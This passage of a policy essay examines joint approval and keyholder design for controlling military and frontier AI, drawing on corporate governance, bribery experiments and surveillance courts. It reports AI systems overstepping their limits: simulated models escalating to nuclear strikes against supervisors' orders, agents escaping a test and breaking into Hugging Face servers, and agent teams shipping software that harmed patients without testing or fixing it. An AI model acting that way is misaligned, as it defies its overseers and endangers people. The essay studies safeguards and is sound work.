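The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants to ban in a separate bill.

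Experiments give reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models acted as national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

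These rules would help stop a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself. But they leave the president's sole authority to order a strike intact, so a president could ask an AI for advice, accept it and order a strike without breaking any of them.

### Limiting the force one person can command

Besides joint approval, Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, so that the weapons are harder to use against domestic opponents. It leaves most of the design for others to develop.

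Limiting how many armed drones each officer can command forces a plotter to recruit more people. Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones, and any 1,000 of them are enough to seize the capital. The plotter needs only one accomplice if a single officer can command them all, but needs ten if no officer can command more than 100. Any of the ten might refuse, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024 when their president declared martial law.

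The limit protects less if the plotter can choose accomplices from the whole country. If each of 100 commanders independently has a 10% chance of being willing to join, the probability that at least ten are willing is about 55%. But if only 20 commanders have drones within reach of the capital, the probability is less than one in 100,000. A government should therefore limit how many autonomous weapons it keeps near the capital as well as how many each officer controls. The plotter also has to find the willing officers without approaching one who would report the plot.

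This protection disappears if a general can send one order that all the drones obey. Each drone would have to reject any order that its own commander hadn't signed, and the general must not have a copy of the commander's key. The general must also not be able to replace a reluctant commander immediately. Otherwise, a president could dismiss officers until ten agreed. To prevent this, new appointments could take effect only after a delay, or need approval from someone outside the chain of command.

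A limit on how much force one person can control would also require a definition of force. A hundred small surveillance drones with grenades are not equivalent to a hundred armed ships, and a limit on the number of machines would encourage armies to build bigger ones. Software updates need joint approval too, even if nobody controls more than 100 drones in the field, because one engineer who could update a fleet of 10,000 would in effect command all of them.

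Some American plans are likely to concentrate control. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal Pentagon memo sets out a plan to bring scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, with initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

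The headquarters could become a single place from which to change the equipment of the whole force, though this doesn't mean that one general will command every drone in battle. Hegseth also promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The Senate committee's draft describes a robotics command that would train and organize forces, while other commands would use them in operations. That division is worth keeping because it separates the officer who prepares the machines from the one who sends them to fight.

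Software may concentrate control further. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that in January the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for systems that let people direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language. An army with such a system would need far fewer skilled operators, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order. Limiting how many vehicles each commander may direct would require the army to use more people than the software needs.

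### If the enemy is faster

Requiring several people to approve military uses of AI may delay an army enough that it loses to a faster opponent. Forethought takes this objection seriously, since protecting democracy at home is of little use if a foreign army defeats the country, and it therefore favours safeguards that don't significantly reduce military capability. Hegseth made the case for haste more bluntly in his January 2026 AI strategy, which uses the phrase "speed wins".

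The objection is strongest for a single use of force. Even one person may not have time to decide on an incoming missile, and an enemy could jam the radio link that carries a second person's approval. Davidovic adds that involving more people may not add more judgement. In one of her examples, a commander asks which of several trucks contains a hostage, and an AI agent combines reports from many sensors and decides which to trust. The agent finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. Two officers who see only that answer would both be relying on the agent's interpretation, much as Bybit's signers relied on the same screen.

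Several people could instead authorize an operation in advance, with limits on its area, duration, types of target and number of machines. One commander could then act as fast as the enemy within those limits. The approval would expire with the operation, and any extension would need new signatures. The machines would have to store the limits so that they still applied if the enemy cut communications. If the battle moved outside the approved area, the commander would have to wait for new signatures, but the keyholders could approve a reserve area beforehand.

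Rival countries could also agree to slow down together. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced such pressures before, but they don't think it is ready for AI. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can show that a drone's software requires three signatures, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz cite a more modest option: governments could tell each other about their military AI without agreeing on limits. That could reduce misunderstandings, but it wouldn't give either side much confidence that the other was waiting for approvals.

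The objection that joint approval is too slow is weakest for operations at home, where a coup would take place. A democracy could build its armed robots to operate against people on its own territory only if several keyholders approved, and give commanders abroad much more freedom. It could exempt defence against missiles and hostile drones, as Directive 3000.09 already does for supervised weapons that protect bases from objects. A sudden invasion would be harder to handle, though armies usually see one coming early enough to prepare an approval.

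A determined president might still order engineers to remove the restriction or claim that a protest was an invasion. If all the keyholders were undersecretaries and generals, the president could also replace those who objected. At least one required approval should therefore come from outside the executive branch, perhaps from a court or from legislative leaders from more than one party.

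## Choosing who holds the keys

An approver from outside the executive branch protects against a president only if the president has no other power over that person. Presidents can dismiss officials, cancel companies' contracts and pressure prosecutors. Chief executives can dismiss staff and control what information reaches their directors. Whoever designs an authorization rule has to look for all such powers, starting with those of the person the rule is meant to constrain.

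### Six questions about each keyholder

- Who appoints them? Someone who can choose among hundreds of candidates can usually find one who needs no persuading.
- Who pays them? Payment includes shares, and the hope of a better job later.
- Who informs them? An honest keyholder who hears only from the person making the request may approve almost anything.
- Who can dismiss them, and how fast?
- Who can prosecute them? An American president has influence over federal prosecutors and can pardon federal crimes, which makes it possible to threaten a keyholder who refuses and protect one who breaks the law by approving.
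- Who replaces them, and what happens while the seat is empty?

Who can dismiss a keyholder matters more than who appoints her. A leader has one chance to appoint a friend, but can threaten dismissal for as long as the keyholder serves. U.S. presidents nominate federal judges but can't remove them, and judges sometimes rule against the president who chose them. A president can more easily control an official appointed by his predecessor if he can dismiss her.

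The table applies the questions to candidates for a lock on an American company's models.

| Keyholder | Who appoints and replaces them? | Who pays them? | Who can remove or punish them? | What would they know? | What would they want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | The board | The company, largely in shares | The board, prosecutors | Nearly everything about the model, less about secret government uses | Growth, and a lead over rivals |
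| Safety staff | Executives | The company | Executives | The model's faults | Safe models, and to keep their jobs |
| Board or trust | Shareholders, or the trustees themselves | Usually the company | Whoever elects them | What executives and reviewers report | The company's success or its stated mission |
| Cloud and chip firms | Their own shareholders | Customers, including the AI company | Governments, through export controls and contracts | How much computing the company uses, but little about why | Sales, or sometimes a rival's failure |
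| Executive branch | The president | Taxpayers | The president | Foreign threats and secret uses | National security, and the president's approval |
| Legislators | Voters | Taxpayers | Voters, colleagues, prosecutors | What officials and companies tell them | Re-election, and their party's advantage |
| Judges | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers | Congress, by impeachment | The evidence put before them | To apply the law without having to judge the technology |
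| Foreign governments | Their own citizens or rulers | Their own taxpayers | Nobody in the United States, short of sanctions or force | What inspectors and spies find | Not to fall behind |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Chance | Whoever runs the panel | Few people formally, though anyone could threaten them | What their briefers tell them | Varied, with no career at stake |

No candidate in the table does well on every criterion. The most knowledgeable people mostly work for the leaders whom the authorization requirement should restrain, while the most independent people rely on others to explain what they are approving.

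### Staff whom the company can dismiss

Safety staff would often be the best-informed keyholders, because they test the models and investigate failures, but they work for the executives whose requests they would judge. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

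*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but gave no specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

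The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

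Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. A company needs to be able to remove someone who leaks secrets or reads an executive's email without permission. But the same power would let it remove a keyholder who kept refusing, and it could give the same explanation in both cases. According to Korbak, a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building straight after the meeting. If the three had been keyholders, OpenAI could have filled their seats with more agreeable people.

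One remedy is to separate an employee's job from their power to approve. The company could still suspend the employee at once, but that power would pass to a deputy whom someone outside the company had chosen in advance. The company couldn't appoint a replacement until an outside body had reviewed the dismissal. This would protect employees better than a company's promise not to retaliate, since the executives with the strongest motive to break the promise may also be the ones who enforce it.

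### A trust that elects the board

Anthropic has tried to put outsiders above its executives. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, and the company designed it to keep them free of any financial interest in Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026, is the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. It describes a structure in which the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

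Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* how the founders' share works. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. With all seven still there, four can presumably outvote all the public shareholders combined.

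The trust has a good way of appointing members. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive doesn't choose them. But members who choose their own successors may come to share one outlook, and voters can't correct that.

The trust has also gained better sources of information. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy log that since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. The trustees need this help. In October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's right to a review is weak because it comes from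 the scaling policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February and revised three more times by the end of May.

An empty seat can change who controls a board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board as it stood in early October. Four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, but it had left one of them empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, who could normally break a tie. The trust had given up its majority without any change to the rules, by leaving the seat empty for five months.

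*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can override the trust if the employees join them. The employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote only on limited matters. If this is right, the trust's independence depends partly on employees being willing to vote against their own chief executive. The lesson of the OpenAI dismissals applies here too, because the chief executive employs them.

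The trust isn't strictly a keyholder, because it chooses directors but does not vote on whether to copy a model's weights or lift its limits. According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the share sale required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust could act through its directors. This would become joint approval if the company also had to wait for the trust's consent. Transfers of the strongest model should be rare enough for five part-time trustees to consider.

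### Suppliers who are also investors

A cloud or chip company could make a lock hard to evade, since it can switch off machines. Its executives don't answer to the AI company's chief executive. But these companies have money at stake, increasingly in more than one way. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November, and that Google bought about $10 billion's worth. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to help pay for that equipment. Google rents machines to Anthropic and competes with it.

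Suppliers in this position gain when their customer trains bigger models and sells more. If Broadcom held a key, it would lose revenue by refusing a training run, and its shares might lose value. Google is both a supplier and a rival, so it might lose or gain from a refusal. A supplier is therefore a poor judge of whether a run is wise. It could still do a narrower job well, such as checking that the other keyholders' signatures are genuine before it turns the machines on.

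### The government acting alone

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had released Fable widely only that week, took both offline. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

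Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for a framework that would let companies voluntarily submit their models for checks before release. Just Security had argued that the president could not lawfully make such checks compulsory without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The Commerce Department used export controls instead. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted them on 30 June after a review. The episode lasted 18 days, so a court would have had little time to rule on it.

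Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says that an Amazon report about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted it. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to it. If this account is right, a supplier with no formal key helped get a model withdrawn by telling someone who had the power to act.

There may have been a good reason for the withdrawal. A government needs some way to stop a dangerous release quickly, and blocking a model is much less alarming than secretly using one. But an official who can take away a company's main product can ask for something in return for restoring it, such as a signature on an unrelated request. OpenAI felt similar pressure that month. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to organizations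 the federal government had vetted.

The government finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers. Whatever the framework contains, approval comes from the executive branch alone, and the president can direct everyone there who takes part.

### Legislators, judges and citizens

Legislators don't owe their seats to the president, though those in the president's party may need the president's support to keep them. Leaders of the opposition have the strongest motive to notice a seizure of power, but they also have a motive to refuse harmless requests if that embarrasses the government. American law limits Congress's ability to choose other people to act for it. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement in which congressional leaders appointed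 some members of the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that people who enforce the law must be appointed in the way the Constitution prescribes.

Judges have the best protection of anyone in the table, because they serve for life and Congress cannot cut their pay. Their main weakness is access to information. The court that approves American intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, in secret, so in 2015 Congress provided for outside advisers to argue the other side in important cases. A judge who approved uses of AI would need such an adviser from the start, with enough technical skill to contradict the company's engineers. Even then, judges tend to defer to the executive on security, as the appeals court majority did in September over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

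Citizens drawn by lot would be the hardest group to pack, since nobody picks them. Criminal juries already make grave decisions this way, but they have weeks and hear from two opposed sides under a judge's supervision. A panel asked to approve a change to a model's training would depend heavily on whoever explained the change. Secrecy rules might also require the government to vet the members, which would give it a way to pick them. Citizens would be most useful for questions that depend on values, such as whether police robots may operate at protests.

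### Four approvals out of seven

Suppose a law requires four of seven keyholders to approve any change to the objectives of an army's AI. The president appoints three of the seven, the company that built the AI appoints two, and a panel of judges appoints two. This looks balanced, because no one appoints a majority of the keyholders.

If the president can also press the company, by threatening its contracts or its permission to export, the president has five of the seven votes and needs only four, so pressing one company keyholder would be enough. The president can also block any act, since four refusals stop it, while the judges' two appointees can neither approve nor block an act on their own. Raising the threshold to five changes nothing, because the president still has five votes. Raising it to six would require one of the judges' appointees to agree, but any two keyholders could then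 block an act.

A rule based on groups would address this more directly by requiring at least one approval from each of the three groups, however many the others supplied. A bill in the US Congress similarly needs a majority in each of two separately elected chambers.

The figures below compare how likely each rule is to allow a wrongful act and to block a rightful one. They are calculated by assuming that each keyholder whom the president does not control has an independent 10% chance of approving a wrongful act, and that each group has a 5% chance of refusing a rightful act as a bloc, for its own reasons.

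| | 4-of-7 | One approval from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval, if the president controls only the three presidential appointees | 0.34 | 0.036 |
| Wrongful approval, if the president also controls the company's two | 1 | 0.19 |
| Blocking a rightful act | 0.007 | 0.14 |

In the first row, under 4-of-7, the president needs any one of four independent people, and the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. Under the group rule, the president needs one of the company's two people and one of the judges' two. The chance of getting someone from each pair is 0.19, so the chance of getting someone from both is 0.19 × 0.19, or 0.036. Once the president controls the company, only the judges' pair offers protection, and the risk is 0.19. Requiring both people in that pair to approve would cut the risk to 0.01, but then either one could stop any change.

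As the last row shows, the group rule would block rightful acts about twenty times as often as 4-of-7, because it takes only one group's refusal to stop an act instead of two. If each group had a 20% chance of refusing, the rule would block nearly half of rightful acts. Each group could also use its veto to demand unrelated favours.

The group rule is therefore worth its drawbacks only for acts that are rare, hard to reverse and very dangerous in the wrong hands, such as changing whom an army's machines obey. For most software updates, a 4-of-7 rule would be enough if the president had no power over the company.

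Before counting votes, whoever drafts such a rule should write down who can pressure whom. Three groups with different names can easily end up depending on the same budget. The power to appoint should also stay divided when a seat falls vacant, or the president could wait for the judges' appointees to retire and replace them.

### Keyholders from rival countries

A president has less control over a foreign government than over any other keyholder. Launching the Thor missiles in England required an officer from each of two countries, but the countries were allies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the series of reports that proposes tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, considers whether rivals could share control too.

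Both sides would first have to trust the lock. Observers have long speculated that the National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards, so another country might reasonably refuse to rely on an American checking chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc could design and make its own version. Everything leaving the enclosure would pass through both chips, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. This would raise overheads from perhaps 5% to 10% of the cost of computing.

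The arrangement amounts to a 2-of-2 lock in hardware. A hidden flaw in one chip can't let a forbidden job through, because the other chip will disagree. But the arrangement should also let either bloc disable the other's machines by making its own chip disagree on purpose. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar worry about having one bloc make the only checking chip for the other, and think it would be safer to let a rival make only the protective enclosure.

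In the simplest version of the plan, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew the licences for it. A more targeted version would let a bloc veto only new kinds of training run that advance the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models. This would interfere less with ordinary business but be harder to build, because somebody has to define what counts as new. Voting by bloc is a group rule that protects each side from being outvoted by the other's allies, which a simple majority of countries would not do.

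A country that is behind in AI has a reason to accept a veto arrangement. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could become impossible to close, and the leader's weapons might eventually defeat the other country's nuclear deterrent. A veto would give the country that is behind something to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie expect the threat of a veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and they don't expect countries to use vetoes often.

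The leader's reason to agree is less clear. Aarne and Petrie argue that a frightened rival might otherwise do something worse. They compare mutual vetoes to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others in which countries deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Refusing a licence is a milder step than attacking a data centre. But this argument will not persuade a leader that thinks it can win before anyone attacks, or one that doubts that all of its rival's chips are under the lock. Inspectors would have to watch the factories and keep a register of chips, and intelligence agencies on both sides would be looking for cheating.

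Foreign keyholders would do more to prevent one country from dominating others than to prevent a coup within a country. They would see the size of a training run long before they learned how a president planned to use the model, and they might not object to the plan if the plotter promised them better relations. No army would let a rival hold a key to its weapons in wartime. Aarne and Petrie note that if an army consists mostly of AI, whoever controls the AI controls the country, and that hardware guarantees might help keep such an army under civilian control. The keyholders would have to be domestic for that purpose.

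### When the keyholders work together

Even independent keyholders could still turn out to share interests. If seven people must approve every large training run, they decide who may compete at the frontier. Companies with seats could approve one another's runs and use safety objections to block a newcomer's. Two blocs of countries could do the same to everyone else. Aarne and Petrie say that countries outside both blocs could trust the double-chip design as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude, but that is a lot of trust to expect from them.

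This objection is serious because a cartel of keyholders would itself be a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. It could form without the members planning it. Each refusal could look prudent by itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell a dangerous project from an unwelcome one, particularly if the evidence was secret. Separating the groups makes it harder to organize a coup but does less against a cartel, since each group might gain from keeping the number of developers small, the company because it would have fewer rivals and the government because it would have fewer companies to watch.

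Keyholders who guard one company's weights can't keep anyone else out of the market, so they would gain little by forming a cartel. The risk is greater when keyholders license chips or training runs for a whole country, because they can shut out competitors. These keyholders should have no stake in any developer, which rules out most of the industry's executives and suppliers. They should have to give written reasons for each refusal, and a refused company should be able to challenge those reasons in a court that none of the keyholders appoints. It would also help to give a vote to those who lose when competition disappears, such as firms that buy AI services or, in an international scheme, smaller countries.

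Narrowing the keyholders' power would help more than any of these. If they could refuse a run only for failing a published test, a cartel would have to corrupt the test as well. But a dangerous run might pass every published test, and the keyholders would then have no lawful way to stop it.

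## Making the second approval a real check

A second approval, even from an independent keyholder, is a real check only if that person stops some bad requests that the first would have approved. Experimenters have tested this by comparing people who decide alone with people who decide in pairs, and some institutions that already require two approvals publish records of their decisions.

### Bribing two officials instead of one

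Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must handle any official business. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send money to another, the official, who could keep or reject it. An official who kept it then chose whether to do the briber a favour in return. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from other participants or a medical charity. The same players met for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

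In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they chose again and then chatted online for a minute. If they still disagreed, the deal failed, so each had a veto.

Single officials completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. If two officials had each decided independently at that rate, both would have agreed about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Pairs actually completed 42% of deals when they split the bribe and 47% when each received the full amount.

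This doesn't quite show that pairs were less honest, because an official could also spoil a deal by keeping the money and doing nothing in return. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out that returning favours would earn them more over the ten rounds. But a plotter would also value keyholders who keep their side of a corrupt bargain.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were offering bribes or taking them. German women, however, were less corrupt in groups. The data file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students.

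*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) reports a more encouraging result from a game with the second person on the briber's side. The rule made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Both bribers had to agree to pay and could not talk to each other, according to *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018).

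Horten suspected that conversation explained the conflicting results and tested this on 177 people. Hers is weak evidence, because it comes from a student seminar paper whose participants played for snacks. Individual officials accepted about half the bribes whether or not they could chat. Without a chat, both officials accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With a 30-second chat, both accepted in 41% of cases, and joint refusals also rose, from 25% to 38%. Talking made the officials agree more often, but a two-of-two rule already blocks a bribe when they disagree, so turning split decisions into agreements could only let more bribes through.

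Like the Munich officials, keyholders would work together repeatedly and be able to talk. But they would risk prison, public disgrace and far greater harm to others, while the students risked a few euros anonymously. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often senior keyholders would join a plot. The effect of conversation seems more likely to apply to keyholders, so a simple precaution is to have them record a first decision before they discuss a request.

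### Pairs who lie together

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied dishonesty without a briber. The first member of a pair privately rolled a die and reported the number. The second saw the report, rolled privately and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each received that many euros. Otherwise, neither got anything. Honest pairs would match one time in six, or 16.7%. Over 20 rounds, the 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time. People who made both rolls themselves reported matches 55% of the time.

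Half of the 20 second players reported a match in every round. They included all five whose partners always reported a six, but only five of the other 15. The researchers interpret a partner's blatant lying as an invitation to join in.

Matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when the second player received a fixed €1 regardless of the result. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player still decided whether the numbers matched. A company should therefore avoid rewarding either the person who makes a request or the keyholder who approves it. Fixed pay didn't make everyone honest, since 42% is still far above the 16.7% expected from honest reports, and some second players lied only to benefit their partners. A British repeat of the experiment gave similar results, and doubling the payments made no significant difference.

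Nobody in that experiment could check a die roll, whereas auditors can often check a keyholder's decision afterwards. Lying also cost only the experimenters money. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a later paper by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in similar experiments. Their article in Scientific American reports that groups lied less when they knew that lying would hurt other participants or a charity. Keyholders might therefore behave better than the pairs in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment if each request makes clear who would suffer from a wrongful approval.

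### Double-checking medicines

To catch honest mistakes, many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer and the second confirms it.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is a study in which 298 nurses were observed giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2020), most nurses followed the double-checking rule but rarely checked independently, and checks that weren't independent made little difference to errors. Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, perhaps because careful nurses are more likely to do so. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic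 review, says adherence to such rules is often inconsistent and warns that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls the second nurse's signature "performative at best". Nurses skipped the independent check because they were short of time, and some thought it pointless to recheck a familiar dose. One nurse said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today" about a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

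Even a genuine check can miss a mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

The overall benefit of double-checking is unclear. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that two checkers are better. But AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) describes a simulation in which pairs of nurses caught more errors. In a newer trial with 82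 nurses, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent checks helped experienced nurses but not those early in their careers, and added about five minutes per set of medicines.

Nurses check many similar doses, and nobody is trying to deceive them. Boredom should be less of a problem for keyholders who approve five requests a year than for those who review every change to a model in use. Independence and experience matter in both settings. A keyholder who starts from a colleague's conclusion will probably add little, and a sound procedure may not help one who doesn't understand the technology catch more errors.

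### Warrants that need a minister and a judge

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals for the most intrusive surveillance. For a warrant to intercept someone's calls, for example, a minister must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions by the standards courts use to judge whether official decisions are lawful, rather than deciding the matter afresh. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the head of the commissioners to decide.

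The commissioners refuse very few warrants, but that doesn't show whether the second approval is a real check. Officials may have learned to send only well-justified applications, in which case the requirement for a second approval is deterring weak ones, or the commissioners may be approving almost anything.

A refusal rate can greatly understate how often reviewers intervene. In 2017, the secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance considered 1,614 applications, according to the Administrative Office of the US Courts. It refused 26 outright, or 1.6%, but it also refused 50 in part and modified 391, so it rejected or changed 29% in total. Some of the changes may have been minor, but judges who were only rubber-stamping applications would have had little reason to make so many.

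That court still failed badly in one case. In 2016 and 2017, four of its judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported in 2019 that the applications contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions. The department later conceded that at least the last two warrants were invalid. Horowitz's staff then examined 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them, and the staff found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all the other 25. The judges did not work for the FBI, but they all depended on it for the facts, much as Bybit's signers depended on one display.

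To tell good applications from lax approval, an inspector would need several kinds of evidence:

- Drafts that officials withdrew or rewrote before submitting them. If the second approval improves applications, there should be many of these, and the changes should be substantial.
- The questions approvers asked and the time they took. A judge who approves a 60-page application in four minutes has not read it.
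- Differences between approvers. If one refuses ten times as often as colleagues who receive similar requests, some of them are applying the wrong standard.
- Audits of approved requests against the original evidence, like the one Horowitz carried out.
- The response to deliberately flawed requests, which is the most direct test because the inspector knows the right answer.

When a body publishes only its approvals and refusals, outsiders lack most of this evidence. The same would be true if an AI company reported only that it had approved 99% of requests for access to its weights.

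### When extra guards reduce security

Adding more approvers may not make up for poor checking. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure.

One reason is shirking. Each guard may pay less attention because others are watching too, and keyholders may do the same.

A single cause can also defeat several guards at once, and an added guard can be that cause. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, and any guard could do so alone, a site with 100 guards has about a 9.5% chance of employing at least one who would. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

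The third reason is that managers who believe a site is well protected may become overconfident and take risks they would otherwise avoid. If a second approval halved the chance of misuse each time someone opened a model's weights, but the company felt safe enough to open them three times as often, the total risk would rise by half.

The problems of shirking and overconfidence apply directly to AI keyholders. Insiders are less of a danger if the added keyholders can only approve requests. Unlike a corrupt guard with access to the weights, a single corrupt keyholder in a 3-of-5 arrangement can't copy them. But each keyholder learns secrets while judging requests and could leak them. An organization should therefore add a keyholder only if that person knows something the others don't or reports to someone different.

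### AI as adviser or approver

Keyholders will want AI help because a change to a model may involve more code and test results than five people can read. Two experiments from November 2026 suggest where that help would be reliable.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, both wrote software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams tended to give up more safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the differences were only about one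 and five points.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and the manager as reviewer. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in a second task, recommending news articles.

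In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one agent was responsible for meeting it and could change any file. The study covered only Anthropic's models, but human keyholders could adopt part of the remedy. For each request, they could name one keyholder to judge the overall effect against a written standard. That keyholder shouldn't have the agent's authority to change any file, because he or she could then alter the model alone.

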